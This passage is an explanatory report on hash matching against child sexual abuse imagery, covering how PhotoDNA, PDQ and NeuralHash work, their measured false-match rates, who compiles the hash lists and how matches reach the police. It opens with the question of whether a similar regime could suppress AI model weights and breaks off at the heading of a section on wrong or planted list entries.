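# Hash matching against child sexual abuse imagery, and whether a similar regime could suppress AI model weights

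## What is hash matching, and why is this the most intensive effort to suppress digital files?

Hash matching recognises a computer file by a short code, known as a hash, that a program computes from the file's contents. The program then looks for that hash in a list of hashes of files somebody wants to find. The best-known use is against child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which means images and videos of the sexual abuse of children, including AI-generated ones where the law covers them. Companies that host, store or carry users' files or messages, known as providers, compare uploads with shared lists of hashes of confirmed CSAM, then remove and report any matches. Many statutes still use the term "child pornography". ICMEC's *Child Sexual Abuse Material*, a review of the law in 196 countries by the International Centre for Missing and Exploited Children, dropped that term because children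 can never consent to such images.

Hash matching can only find copies of known files. This is useful against CSAM because the same files circulate for years and each further copy does harm.

### Why each copy does harm

Circulating images of abuse can keep harming the victim after the abuse has ended, even when thousands of copies already exist. *United States of America v. Michael M. Monzel* (Millett, 2019), a US federal appeals court opinion, describes the case of "Amy", whose uncle abused her when she was eight and nine in order to make images of her. She had therapy in 1998 and 1999, and by the end her therapist considered her "back to normal". At 17 she learned that the images were circulating on the internet, which renewed the trauma. By 2014 the people who possessed her image easily numbered in the thousands. That year the US Supreme Court, ruling on Amy's claim against another man,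 held that every viewing of such an image repeats the victim's abuse.

American courts have had to translate that principle into dollar amounts. In Monzel's case, the trial court set Amy's losses from the continuing traffic at $3,243,195 and ordered Monzel, who had held a single image of her, to pay $7,500. The appeals court upheld the award. The Supreme Court had conceded that nobody could trace a definite part of the loss to one possessor, but it had also ruled out a merely token sum.

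Survivors describe the more concrete danger of being recognised. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Experiences of child sexual abuse material survivors* draws on answers from 281 people. Of the 135 who addressed the question, 100 worried that someone would recognise them from the images. Eighty-two had been recognised, and 78 of those had then suffered further harassment or abuse. People who answer such a survey are not a random sample, so the figures are weak evidence of how common recognition is, but they do show that harassment or abuse tends to follow it.

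The clinical research points the same way, but there is little of it. Forrester Fellowes, Kloess and Gladden (2026), in *The psychological impact on and mental health outcomes for victim-survivors*, found 18 usable studies of abuse with an online element. They identified the permanence of images as a separate theme, tied to constant watchfulness and a fear that the material will resurface. Most of the quantitative studies collected data at only one point in time, and several covered online grooming or solicitation more broadly, so they cannot separate the harm of circulation from the harm of the original abuse.

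The same files are reported repeatedly. In the United States, providers send their reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) through a system called the CyberTipline. According to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*, images of one child have circulated for 20 years and have appeared more than 1.4 million times in submissions to the centre. Providers sent 29.4 million images in 2025, of which 13.9 million were unique. Repetition was more common among videos, with 7.3 million unique files out of 26.3 million.

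### Hashes, lists and known material

Hashes fall into two families. A cryptographic hash depends on the exact bytes of a file and changes completely if a single bit changes. SHA-256, a widely used standard, turns the word "hello" into a code of 64 characters beginning 2cf24dba. The word "Hello" differs from "hello" by one bit in a computer's memory, but its code begins 185f8db3, and comparing the two codes would not reveal that the words are related. Two files with the same cryptographic hash are, for practical purposes, the same file. The weakness of this method is that altering one pixel of a photograph gives it a new hash, and many services resize every picture that a user posts.

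A perceptual hash describes how an image looks, so that similar images get similar codes. Ofcom's *Overview of Perceptual Hashing Technology* (2022), by the British communications regulator, works through a toy version. A program shrinks a photograph, turns it grey and cuts it into a grid of five squares by five. Each square gets a 1 or a 0 according to whether it is brighter or darker than the average of all 25, and the digits in order make up the hash:

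01000 01010 01010 01111 11011

If someone saves the photograph at half the size, nearly every square stays on the same side of the average. Perhaps one square close to the average crosses it, so the new hash differs from the old in one digit out of 25.

With perceptual hashes, then, what counts is how far apart two codes are, and someone has to decide how far is too far. That limit is the match threshold. In symbols, a file *s* matches a list *D* if at least one hash *h′* in *D* satisfies

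d(h(*s*), *h′*) ≤ ε,

where h(*s*) is the hash of the file, d the distance between two hashes and ε the threshold. With ε set at two digits, the toy system would catch the resized photograph. A higher setting would catch more heavily altered copies, and also more pictures that have nothing to do with the original. Ofcom notes that no known perceptual hash is free of both kinds of error.

The comparison covers the whole picture without recognizing what is in it. In Ofcom's example, two very similar photographs of different hamburgers may match, while two very different photographs of the same hamburger should not.

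A hash list is a shared collection of hashes of confirmed CSAM. It lets a provider search for these images without keeping copies of them, which is important where possessing them is a crime. Known material consists of files that a reviewer has confirmed as CSAM and whose hashes are on a list. All other CSAM is new material, which hash matching does not detect, even if a person would easily recognize it.

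PhotoDNA, the perceptual hash behind most of this work, was designed to find copies of abuse images that people had already identified. Farid, in *Lessons learned from two decades of combatting CSAM*, recalls that technology companies formed a coalition against online child exploitation in 2003 but had not agreed on a workable tool by 2008. Hany Farid was then a computer scientist at Dartmouth College. In *Digital Crime Scenes*, a podcast interview with Fairbrother, he said the companies had objected that no software could judge whether a picture showed a child, whether the child was under age and whether the content was sexual. Farid agreed with them. But Ernie Allen, who then led NCMEC, mentioned at a meeting in Washington that its staff had already identified millions of images by eye, and that the same ones kept circulating year after year. Farid proposed to stop the redistribution of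 those images first and leave the rest for later. Microsoft's researchers created the underlying technology, Farid helped to develop it, and the company donated it to NCMEC on 15 December 2009. Microsoft (2009) described the first targets as images of the penetration of a confirmed prepubescent child, which left little room for dispute. By May 2011, when Facebook adopted PhotoDNA, Microsoft was using it in Bing, SkyDrive and Hotmail, according to The Dartmouth's *Facebook chooses Farid's photo recognition tool* (2011).

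### One file, from review to investigation

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is the British body that confirms CSAM and has it removed. IWF's *Our Methodology and Data Standards* describes how it handles a photograph that an analyst finds on a website. An assessor decides whether the picture meets the criminal threshold in British law and records the severity of the abuse and the apparent age and sex of each child. Software then creates a hash, which goes on the IWF's list. IWF's *Annual Report 2025* records that the foundation added hashes of 317,101 new images and videos in 2025. NCMEC runs its own list, and its analysts review each file at least three times before adding it. At the end of 2025, NCMEC was sharing more than 12.1 million hashes with 78 providers.

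Months later somebody uploads a copy of the photograph to a service that uses one of these lists. The service computes the upload's hash, finds the match and takes the file down. If the company is American, federal law requires it to report the image to the CyberTipline. NCMEC also runs hash matching on incoming reports so that its staff can skip pictures they have already seen and look at newer ones. NCMEC works out where the upload probably came from and passes the report to the police there. In 2025, 77 per cent of reports concerned users outside the United States.

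Farid told Fairbrother that people who trade in CSAM tend to hold hundreds or thousands of images, so a match on one known image can support a warrant for police to search the rest. Any new material goes to reviewers, and its hashes are added to the list.

### Is it the most intensive effort of its kind?

Copyright enforcement is the obvious rival for the most intensive effort to suppress digital files. Content ID, YouTube's system for recognising copyrighted works, also compares uploads with a reference database. YouTube offers it only to owners with exclusive rights to a substantial body of work that users often upload. These owners supply reference copies, and when a video matches, YouTube follows the owner's standing instruction to block it, run advertisements on it or merely track its audience. The table compares the two regimes on seven features that make an effort to suppress a file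 more or less intensive.

| Feature | CSAM matching | Content ID |
|---|---|---|
| Possession is itself a crime | In most countries | Not ordinarily, for a private copy |
| Lawful uses of the file | Almost none | Many |
| Agreement across states | Wide, with gaps | Wide |
| Shared lists | Across dozens of providers | One company's database |
| Automatic scanning | Where the provider chooses or the law demands it | On every video uploaded |
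| Duty to report | In the United States and some other countries | None |
| Prison | For possession as well as distribution | For some deliberate piracy |

The deepest difference is in lawful use. A film clip may be on YouTube under licence, as a quotation in a review, or against the owner's wishes but to the owner's profit, and the file looks the same in each case. Rights holders mostly prefer the profit, and YouTube leaves those videos online. Music In Africa's *YouTube pays $12b via Content ID, boosts music monetisation* reports that over 90 per cent of Content ID claims in 2024 led to advertising revenue for the owner. The same video may earn money in one country while blocked in another. Disputes are rare, but uploaders who contest a claim win more often than not, according to Van der Sar (2026), in *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. A confirmed CSAM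 image, by contrast, has no licensed version, and hardly anyone outside police work, the courts and the bodies that compile the lists has a lawful reason to hold it, so a correct match is almost enough to establish that a copy is illegal.

States broadly agree on banning CSAM, but not all of them punish possession. Salter (2025), in *The forgotten victims of the internet*, writes that producing, sharing or possessing CSAM is illegal in almost every country, but the count for possession is lower. By November 2023 ICMEC judged the law sufficient in 138 countries, meaning that it met at least four of five criteria, up from 27 in the first edition of 2006. Ten countries had no specific law. Another 48 had some legislation, but 28 of these did not punish possession without intent to distribute. At least 38 of the 196 countries therefore leave such possession unpunished, and there may be a few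 more, since a country can miss one criterion and still count as sufficient. Agreement on copyright is at least as broad, since more than 180 countries belong to the Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty. But those countries have agreed that authors may control their works, and an author may be glad to see a work spread.

Copyright enforcement involves far more matching than the detection of child sexual abuse imagery. Content ID processed a record 2.5 billion claims in 2025, 14 per cent more than the year before. According to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*, automated detection produced more than 99 per cent of the 2024 total. Providers' reports to the CyberTipline in 2025 contained 61.8 million files, roughly one for every forty claims, and some of those files were found without hash matching. The gap mostly reflects how much music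 and film people reuse, but obligations and motives also differ. American companies use NCMEC's list voluntarily. Content ID was in service before PhotoDNA, and Farid attributes its earlier arrival to the film and music industries' threats to sue YouTube for billions of dollars.

The duty to report CSAM is also less uniform than its reputation suggests. An American provider must report suspected CSAM once it becomes aware of it, but in 2018 ICMEC found that only 32 countries required internet service providers to report it. No platform has to tell the police about an unlicensed song. An uploader who receives a Content ID claim normally loses at most the video or the income from it, whereas Monzel received ten years in prison on one count of distributing CSAM and one of possessing it.

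Virus scanning is perhaps a closer rival in reach, since the large mail services check every attachment, and Farid likens PhotoDNA to it. But people who receive viruses want to be rid of them, and security researchers openly keep and exchange samples. Shared hash databases also exist for terrorist content and intimate images of adults, but they have less legal backing.

Other systems scan more, but the effort against child sexual abuse imagery is the most intensive in the sense that no other large matching system combines criminal liability for merely keeping a file with lists shared among competing companies. That combination is the reason for asking whether the approach could extend to model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model. Anyone with the weights file and suitable hardware can run the model. Once a developer has released the weights, people can copy them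 like any other file, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

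## How does PhotoDNA recognise an altered image, and how often is it wrong?

PhotoDNA reduces a picture to 144 numbers that record where it gets lighter and darker. Resizing or compressing a photograph changes those numbers only slightly, so the copy still matches. The European Commission has repeated a figure of one false match in 50 billion for PhotoDNA, but nobody seems to have published the test behind it.

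### From a picture to 144 numbers

Microsoft has never published the full PhotoDNA algorithm. Martin Steinebach, who works on media forensics at the German research institute Fraunhofer SIT, pieced together the main steps in *Robustness and Collision-Resistance of PhotoDNA* (2024), using papers by the algorithm's creators and a Microsoft presentation.

The program first turns the picture grey and shrinks it to 26 by 26 pixels, whatever its original size. This removes colour and fine detail, which everyday compression and resizing mostly disturb. The program then divides the small picture into six rows of six cells. Each cell is six pixels square and overlaps each neighbour by two pixels, so a feature on the border between two cells counts in both.

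Within each cell the program measures brightness gradients, or how steeply the brightness changes from one pixel to the next. It adds them up into four totals: brightening from left to right, darkening from left to right, brightening from top to bottom, and darkening from top to bottom. Each total becomes a number from 0 to 255, and 255 seems to stand for "255 or more". With four totals for each of 36 cells, the hash has 144 numbers. Each number takes up eight bits, so the hash is 1,152 bits long. Farid says computing the hash takes about two milliseconds per image.

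The usual way to compare two hashes *x* and *y* is the Euclidean distance:

d(*x*, *y*) = √[(x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + … + (x₁₄₄ − y₁₄₄)²]

Identical hashes have a distance of 0, and the largest possible distance is 3,060. The pictures count as a match if the distance is no greater than a set threshold. Microsoft has not disclosed the threshold it uses, or even whether it measures distance this way.

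A four-by-four-pixel picture is small enough to work through by hand. The table shows three such pictures, with 0 as black and 255 as white. The second is a copy of the first with every pixel 10% brighter, and the third is a different picture. Each picture is divided into four non-overlapping two-by-two cells, and the totals for each cell are listed in the order given above.

| | Original | Brightened copy | Different picture |
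|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels, row 1 | 50 50 60 100 | 55 55 66 110 | 30 30 50 50 |
| Pixels, row 2 | 50 50 60 100 | 55 55 66 110 | 90 90 50 50 |
| Pixels, row 3 | 50 90 90 90 | 55 99 99 99 | 60 60 90 50 |
| Pixels, row 4 | 50 90 90 30 | 55 99 99 33 | 60 60 90 50 |
| Top left cell | 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 120 0 |
| Top right cell | 80 0 0 0 | 88 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 |
| Bottom left cell | 80 0 0 0 | 88 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 |
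| Bottom right cell | 0 60 0 60 | 0 66 0 66 | 0 80 0 0 |
| Distance from original | 0 | 14 | 177 |

In the top right cell of the original, brightness rises from 60 to 100 in both rows, so the first total is 40 + 40 = 80. In the brightened copy it rises from 66 to 110, which gives 88. Across all 16 numbers, the copy is at a distance of 14 from the original, and the different picture is at a distance of 177. Any threshold between 14 and 177 separates the copy from the different picture.

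Adding 20 to every pixel, instead of increasing each by a tenth, would have left the code unchanged, because the differences between neighbours would have stayed the same. Steinebach saw much the same when he ran simple drawn shapes through the real algorithm. Paler versions of two shapes had exactly the same hashes as the originals. He could not tell whether PhotoDNA evens out the contrast beforehand or whether the totals had reached the maximum of 255.

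### PDQ, NeuralHash and video

Meta open-sourced its own hash, PDQ, in 2019. Twenning, Baier and Göbel (2023) describe how it works in *Using Perceptual Hashing for Targeted Content Scanning*. PDQ converts a picture to greyscale, shrinks it to 64 by 64 pixels, and applies a discrete cosine transform, which rewrites the picture as a sum of wave patterns ranging from broad to fine. It keeps the strengths of 256 patterns that matter most to human perception. Each strength above the median becomes a 1 and the rest become 0, giving a 256-bit hash. The distance between two hashes is the number of bits that differ. PDQ also gives each picture a quality score, which Ofcom says helps providers spot nearly featureless pictures, such as a large expanse of one colour, that are more likely to match by chance.

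Apple built NeuralHash, which uses machine learning, to check photographs on people's own devices, a plan it announced in 2021 and later withdrew. The program resizes a picture to 360 by 360 pixels and keeps the colour. A neural network then converts the picture into a list of numbers, and a further step compresses that list into only 96 bits. Apple trained the network to give similar numbers to pictures that look alike, not to recognise abuse.

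Video needs an extra step, because a three-minute film at 30 frames a second contains 5,400 still pictures. Farid told Fairbrother in 2021 that the simplest solution is to list a few key frames of each known video, then hash perhaps every tenth or thirtieth frame of an upload. Hashing every thirtieth frame would leave 180 to check. PhotoDNA for Video, released in 2018, also works on individual frames. YouTube's engineers had built CSAI Match in 2014, and Meta released TMK+PDQF in 2019. Farid complained that the industry had still not agreed on a standard, although by his estimate about half of the material reported to NCMEC was video.

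### Where to set the threshold

No threshold can avoid both missed copies and false matches, because a few heavily altered copies are further from their originals than some different photographs are from each other. Farid described PhotoDNA to Fairbrother as a compromise between catching altered copies and distinguishing different pictures.

Steinebach measured both errors on 2,000 photographs of cheerleaders, a demanding test because the poses are similar. He scaled each photograph to 400 pixels on its longer side, then made copies by compressing, resizing and trimming it. For each threshold he counted the copies that still matched their originals. He then compared all 2,000 originals with one another to count false matches.

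| Threshold | Heavily compressed copies found | Half-size copies found | Originals falsely matching another |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 47.2% | 42.5% | 0 |
| 100 | 90.5% | 89.8% | 0 |
| 150 | 98.7% | 98.7% | 0 |
| 175 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 0 |
| 225 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.3% |
| 300 | 100% | 100% | 0.6% |

The heavily compressed copies were JPEG files saved at quality 30 out of 100, which visibly damages a picture. PhotoDNA recognised them about as often as copies saved at quality 80, presumably because shrinking every image to 26 by 26 pixels removes most of the damage. Raising the threshold beyond 175 gained very little, and at 500 at least 19 per cent of the originals falsely matched another photograph.

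PhotoDNA was less reliable on cropped images. Trimming one row and one column of pixels made almost no difference, but performance fell as more of the image was removed, and Steinebach concluded that PhotoDNA's reputation for withstanding crops is only partly deserved.

He also used a larger and more varied collection of everyday photographs. Of 40,000 heavily compressed copies, 98.3 per cent were within a distance of 150 of their originals and 99.2 per cent within 175. To look for false matches, he compared 600 randomly chosen photographs with a set of 160,000. The closest pair, at a distance of 50, was a correct match between colour and black-and-white versions of the same photograph. The next closest, at 221, was two shots from one series.

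Steinebach recommended a threshold between 150 and 175, but he warned that a service checking billions of images a day might need a lower one. His tests could not establish how much lower, because they compared 600 photographs with 160,000 others. That makes about 96 million comparisons, far too few to reveal an error that occurs once in several billion. The tests also covered only ordinary handling of files. People who deliberately alter an image can defeat perceptual hashes while leaving it recognisable to a human viewer.

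### One in 50 billion of what?

The figure of one in 50 billion is older than PhotoDNA itself. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel, in *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, a study for the USENIX Security conference of 2026, quote the requirements that Microsoft, NCMEC and Farid set in 2008 for any detection technology. It had to:

- analyse an image in under two milliseconds;
- wrongly classify an image as child pornography no more than once in 50 billion;
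- classify such images correctly at least 99 per cent of the time;
- extract or share no identifiable content.

Eleven years later, Farid (2019) used the number to describe PhotoDNA's performance. In *Fostering a Healthier Internet to Protect Consumers*, written testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, he gave "an expected error rate of approximately 1 in 50 billion". He did not say how the rate was derived, and may simply have repeated the design target. In 2023 the European Commission told the European Parliament that the rate was no more than one in 50 billion "based on testing". Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel trace that statement to Farid's testimony and know of no independent evaluation that confirms the rate.

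Other impressive accuracy figures are just as poorly supported. Steinebach mentions a claim, attributed to an NCMEC study, that PhotoDNA produces fewer than one false match in a trillion and misses fewer than 2 per cent of copies. He suspects that these figures combine measurements with mathematical assumptions. Researchers have also partly reconstructed pictures from their PhotoDNA hashes, which weakens the promise that a hash reveals nothing about the image. Steinebach questions how much of the reconstructed detail comes from the hash and how much from the reconstruction program's training images.

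Even if the rate of one in 50 billion is correct, its meaning depends on whether the 50 billion are comparisons between two hashes or uploaded images, each of which a provider compares with an entire list. For simplicity, the following example treats all 12.1 million hashes on NCMEC's list as PhotoDNA hashes, although shared lists mix several kinds.

If the rate applies to each comparison, the expected number of false matches for one innocent image is

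12,100,000 × 1/50,000,000,000 ≈ 0.00024,

or about 242,000 for every billion images. If it applies to each image, a billion images produce 0.02 false matches. The two interpretations differ by a factor of 12.1 million, the length of the list.

Farid testified that Facebook received about a billion uploads a day. If all of them were innocent images, a false-match rate of one in 50 billion images would produce one false match every 50 days. The same rate per comparison would produce 242,000 a day, or 88 million a year, more than the 61.8 million files that all providers together reported to the CyberTipline in 2025. Not every upload is an image, and Facebook may use a shorter list, a stricter threshold or human review before it reports anything. Still, these figures suggest that ordinary uploads match by chance less often than once in 50 billion comparisons.

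The public statements do not settle which meaning is right. The 2008 requirement referred to misclassifying "an image", which suggests a rate per image. But Farid told Fairbrother that PhotoDNA hashes were "distinct on the order of one to approximately 50 billion", which sounds more like a rate per comparison of two images. Apple was clearer about NeuralHash. It promised a less than one in a trillion chance per year of wrongly flagging a given account, and its engineers have said that the system would flag an account only after around 30 images matched.

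### When faces collide

Diane Leblanc-Albarel and Bart Preneel, researchers at KU Leuven, looked for false matches in a much larger number of comparisons. They used 202,599 photographs of celebrities' faces, blurred versions of those faces, and 202,599 pictures without people. They computed the hashes using NeuralHash taken from an iPhone and leaked code for PhotoDNA. They then searched each set for natural collisions, pairs of different-looking pictures that match although nobody has altered them to match.

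The pictures without people produced no false matches with either hash, but the faces did. The set of faces included at least 4,629 duplicates or near-duplicates, and without those there are about 19.6 billion possible pairs. The last column of the table shows that number divided by the number of false matches among the unblurred faces.

| Hash and threshold | False pairs | Images hashed before the first | Approximate rate per comparison |
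|---|---|---|---|
| NeuralHash, identical codes | 12 | 70,000 (2¹⁶·¹) | 1 in 1.6 billion |
| PhotoDNA, 150 | 1 | 131,000 (2¹⁷) | 1 in 20 billion |
| PhotoDNA, 175 | 32 | 25,000 (2¹⁴·⁶) | 1 in 600 million |

An ideal 96-bit hash should produce its first collision only after about 2⁴⁸ (281 trillion) images. NeuralHash fell far short because its bits are neither balanced nor independent when all the pictures are of faces. In an ideal hash, each bit is set to 1 for about half of all pictures. Among the faces, 30 of the 96 bits were set to 1 for less than 35 per cent or more than 65 per cent of pictures, and many pairs of bits tended to have the same value or opposite values. As a result, the hash distinguishes faces about as well as an ideal 31-bit hash. Heavy blurring made the faces even more alike and raised the number of collisions from 12 to 270.

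PhotoDNA's 1,152 bits shrink in the same way, to the equivalent of about 34 bits at a threshold of 150 and 29 bits at 175. Part of the loss comes from accepting hashes that are close but not identical, and part from the uneven spread of values in the hashes. Steinebach had also noticed this unevenness. Across 160,000 photographs, the average value in a hash was about 64, whereas an even spread would give 127.5.

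In 2022, Ofcom published an exact natural collision in NeuralHash, between two unrelated pictures from a public image collection. Although Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel describe their later Leuven study as the first to show such collisions, its new contributions are a count of them and evidence that NeuralHash is weakest on faces.

The early collisions do not mean that one upload in 25,000 or 131,000 would match a list of known CSAM, because they were matches between any two images in a set. Finding such a match is like finding a shared birthday. A room of 23 people contains 253 pairs, and the chance that at least two people share a birthday is slightly better than even. The chance that any of them was born on a date chosen in advance, say 1 March, is about 6 per cent. Checking uploads against a provider's list is more like the second case, since an upload has to match one of the listed hashes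 rather than another user's photograph. For an ideal 96-bit hash and a list of 12.1 million, the first chance match would take more than 2⁷² uploads, compared with 2⁴⁸ for a collision between two uploads.

Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel estimate that in a collection of 100 million faces, 0.51 per cent of the images would falsely match another at a threshold of 150, and 16.1 per cent at 175. These percentages are high because each image is compared with 100 million others. The rates in the table imply that about 0.06 per cent of uploads would falsely match a list of 12.1 million hashes at 150, and about 2 per cent at 175. Even these figures assume that uploads and listed images resemble one another as closely as celebrity portraits do.

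The two researchers conclude from their percentages that PhotoDNA misses the requirement of one in 50 billion by many orders of magnitude. For faces, this is right if the requirement means one false match per 50 billion images, because 0.06 per cent is some 30 million times higher. The conclusion does not follow if the requirement means one false match per 50 billion comparisons. At that rate, 19.6 billion pairs should contain 0.4 false matches on average, so finding one at a threshold of 150 is unremarkable, and a single pair is too little evidence to establish a rate. The 32 false matches at a threshold of 175 clearly exceed the requirement on either interpretation. They also undercut Steinebach's advice that 175 is a safe setting, at least for a service that handles many portraits.

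In the study, PhotoDNA also missed 24.1 per cent of the near-duplicates at 150 and 17.8 per cent at 175, but it missed only about 1 per cent of Steinebach's compressed and resized copies. Steinebach made every copy from a single file, whereas the Leuven near-duplicates include separate photographs of a person in almost the same pose. PhotoDNA is meant to find copies of a known photograph, so some of the Leuven misses are not really errors.

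Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel notified both companies. Apple reproduced all of the NeuralHash results, acknowledged the problem and said it was investigating solutions. Microsoft began discussions, and the researchers say that their PhotoDNA results hold for the version now in use. They could not repeat the test on real CSAM, which is more varied than the mostly frontal, uniform celebrity portraits they used, so false matches may well be rarer. They asked organisations with access to such material for help with an independent evaluation, but none had agreed when they submitted the study.

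## Who decides what goes on the hash lists, and what happens after a match?

A correct match shows only that a file is a copy of something on a list. Whether the file is illegal depends on the judgement of the people who listed the original, most of whom work for non-profit organisations, not for courts or the police.

### The main lists

NCMEC's own list contains 12.1 million hashes of files that its analysts consider child pornography under American federal law. NCMEC also hosts lists that providers share with each other, and lists that providers receive from hotlines, which take reports of illegal material from the public. NCMEC's *Briefly* describes the hashes on these other lists as "suspected" CSAM, so some may not have had the three reviews that NCMEC requires for its own list.

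The IWF's list had 3,224,085 hashes at the end of 2025, including 175,011 for videos, according to the IWF's *All-time hash data*. The list began in 2015 with five users: Facebook, Google, Microsoft, Twitter and Yahoo. By 2025, 54 of the IWF's more than 200 members subscribed to it. The IWF also supplies its PhotoDNA hashes through NCMEC's platform, according to the IWF's *Landmark data sharing agreement to help safeguard victims of sexual abuse imagery*, so adding up the lists' totals would count some images twice.

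INTERPOL, the international police organisation, runs both a database for detectives and a hash list for companies. The database held more than six million images and videos in 2025, and police in 72 countries could use it, according to INTERPOL's *Innovation*. Officers use it to identify people by comparing wallpaper, bedding and voices across files, and they can upload pictures that show a possible victim or offender in other settings. INTERPOL (2026) reported that the database had helped police identify 65,181 children by the end of July 2026. Companies receive the much narrower baseline list, which contains hashes of the most severe material. In *Preventing the circulation of child sexual abuse material* (2023), INTERPOL's member countries approved a standard agreement for supplying the list to private companies and international bodies.

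The Canadian Centre for Child Protection runs another database and lets companies check files against it through a tool called Shield, part of the centre's web-crawling project. Thorn, an American non-profit, sells a matching product called Safer to companies that do not want to build their own system.

### Different laws and a common baseline

Countries define CSAM differently. Kuo and Raidma (2024) compared the laws of 61 countries in *Global CSAM Legislative Overview*, written for INHOPE, the international network of hotlines. Drawings were illegal in 44 countries, sometimes only in certain contexts, and digitally generated material was illegal in 40. Sexual images of an adult who looks like a child were illegal in 27 and legal in 23. All 61 countries banned sexual images of a child who looks like an adult, but enforcement differed. In Poland, nobody acts on such an image without reliable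 information about the person's age. Sweden punishes possession only if the image and its context make it evident that the person is under 18.

INTERPOL's baseline avoids most of these disputes by covering only material that every country should regard as illegal. INTERPOL's *Blocking and categorizing content* sets three conditions:

- the file shows a real child who appears prepubescent;
- it contains serious sexual abuse that directly or indirectly targets a child;
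- three independent reviewers have confirmed both points.

INTERPOL states that such material is illegal in all 196 of its member countries. ICMEC found that ten countries had no specific law on CSAM in 2023, which is hard to reconcile with INTERPOL's statement unless general obscenity laws cover the material there. The statement cannot mean that possession is a crime everywhere. Still, a company that operates in many countries can remove baseline material with very little legal risk.

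Reaching agreement on the baseline meant leaving out teenagers, drawings and AI-generated images of children who do not exist. The IWF's analysts easily find images of 16- and 17-year-olds, but they must be certain that a person is under 18 before they can ask for an image's removal. Sometimes they can confirm the person's age in the Child Abuse Image Database, the British police's national collection. Once police have identified a victim, an analyst may be able to get images of that teenager removed from hundreds of web addresses.

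A second solution is to attach enough labels to each hash for providers to choose what they need. The IWF grades the severity of the abuse under British sentencing guidelines, from category A (which includes penetration and sadism) to category C (other indecent images). It also labels age and sexual activity, and says that together these labels make its hashes fit the laws of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, as well as the baseline. INHOPE's *Global Standard Project* has developed a common set of labels with the same aim. A Danish provider, for example, could use these labels to leave out drawings, which are legal in Denmark.

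### How often reviewers agree

Even under a single law, reviewers have to judge ages and poses by eye. Rottier, van Eeten and Zannettou (2026), in *Gold Standard or Gold-Plated?*, tested how often reviewers agree. One Dutch police reviewer had already sorted 2,031 images and videos into CSAM, animal pornography and other material. Two colleagues who do this work every day then reclassified the same files, 1,000 without seeing earlier votes and the other 1,031 with those votes visible.

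Agreement was 89.4 per cent when the votes were hidden and 97.1 per cent when they were visible. Raw percentages flatter reviewers when most files belong in one category, because even careless votes will often coincide. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. The researchers reported 0.670 with hidden votes, which implies a chance agreement of about 68 per cent, and 0.893 with visible ones. Some of that improvement may come from reviewers following their colleagues. Even with the votes visible, at least one of the three reviewers dissented on 8.4 per cent of files.

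Rottier and colleagues went through 49 disputed files with the two reviewers and found that the most common difficulty was recognising that a picture belonged to a series. Dutch case law allows police to classify a harmless-looking picture as CSAM if it belongs to a set in which at least one item shows explicit abuse. The reviewers disagreed when only one of them recognised the setting or logo. A moderator at a provider who saw only that picture might well think it had been listed by mistake.

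Experts disagree about how many reviewers should check each file. Of the 14 experts the researchers interviewed, seven favoured three checks and seven favoured two. Supporters of a third check said that reviewers' judgements differ and that some click the wrong button. Opponents said that it exposes another person to distressing material and takes time away from unassessed files. An expert from a Canadian hotline, which has moved from three reviewers to two, called triple checking a "massive waste of time and reviewers". Both positions are reasonable, because a third reviewer matters mainly when the child is older or the pose is ambiguous. One organisation in the study already varies the number of checks, requiring several for material involving children of 14 and over.

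### From a match to the police

Some providers remove a matching file automatically, while others have an employee look at it first. Providers may also block the user's account. A useful report to the CyberTipline contains the file, details of the user and a possible location for the child or the offender.

NCMEC's systems compare the reported files with those its analysts have already labelled, which numbered 77.1 million at the end of 2025. The labels describe the type of content, the child's estimated age, and features such as violence or the presence of an infant. The systems label known files automatically, so analysts can focus on unfamiliar ones, where the abuse is more likely to be ongoing. In 2025 NCMEC marked more than 53,000 reports as urgent for the police, some because a child was in immediate danger.

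NCMEC must then find the right police force. It has contacts with law enforcement in 170 countries and territories, and INTERPOL forwards reports to some of the others. Within the United States, reports go to state and local agencies, including specialist task forces on internet crimes against children. If NCMEC can tell only that the user was in the United States, the report goes to federal agencies. Police can sort reports by priority and pass them to other forces through a case management system that NCMEC developed with support from Meta and the US Justice Department.

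NCMEC sorts reports into two classes by how much the police can do with them. A referral contains enough information to act on. An informational report either lacks that information or concerns a "viral" image that NCMEC has received many times before. Police can still see informational reports. In 2025 NCMEC made more than 18.8 million referrals and classed more than 4.5 million reports as informational. Together these exceed the 21.3 million reports it received that year, so the two totals must overlap or include older reports.

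Hash matching is of limited use to investigations because lists most reliably catch the files that have circulated most widely, and police may learn very little from another copy of such a file. The match still allows the provider to take the copy down.

When NCMEC finds an image on a company's service, it can also ask the company to remove it. It sent more than 172,000 such notices in 2025, and removal took 2.6 days on average. It keeps sending notices until the company deals with the image.

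### How small providers get access

A small forum or image host may have nobody who can set up hash matching. In April 2025 the IWF launched Image Intercept, with money from the British Home Office, to connect such services to its list. IWF's *Image Intercept* describes a tool that a small company can add to its site with little technical work. The IWF confirms that each applicant is eligible, and the tool is free for up to a million checks a month. Services may use it only to detect, block and remove known CSAM.

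The tool combines PhotoDNA, cryptographic hashes and a third method from an Icelandic company, Videntifier. If an upload matches, the tool blocks it before the site stores or shares it. IFTAS's *IWF Offers Fediverse a Way to Block CSAM* (2025) recommended it to the operators of the Fediverse, a network of independently run social media servers. Many of these operators had asked how to meet their legal obligations. The owner of Zupimages, an image host, told the IWF that the authorities had suspended his service over CSAM, and that he had only been able to react after the event.

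By the end of 2025 Image Intercept had checked 12,607,541 files and found 16,339 matches, about one in 770. That rate is a poor guide to small sites in general, because the IWF also aims the tool at high-risk services. A single site at the free limit could submit 12 million files in a year, almost as many as the tool had checked in total, so it was still checking very little of what people upload to small platforms.

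### Could a wrong or planted entry get through?

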